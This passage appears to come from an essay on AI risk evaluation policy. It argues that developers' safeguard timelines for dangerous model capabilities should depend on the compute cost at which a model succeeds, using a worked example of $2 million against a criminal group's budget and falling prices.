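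Very large computing budgets can also raise false alarms. Suppose a model uses $2 million of computation to find a serious flaw that a skilled person could have found for $50,000. A criminal would have no financial reason to use the model. OpenAI partly accounts for this by tracking only dangers that people couldn't already cause at the same scale or cost with older tools. If every false alarm like this delayed a release, developers would have a good reason not to run expensive tests.

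It makes more sense to tie the developer's response to the cost at which the model succeeds. If the criminal group can already afford that cost, the developer needs safeguards before release. If success costs $2 million, 20 times what the group has, the developer has some time to prepare them. If prices fall at the average rate, the group could afford it in about 14 months, or sooner if somebody builds a better scaffold.
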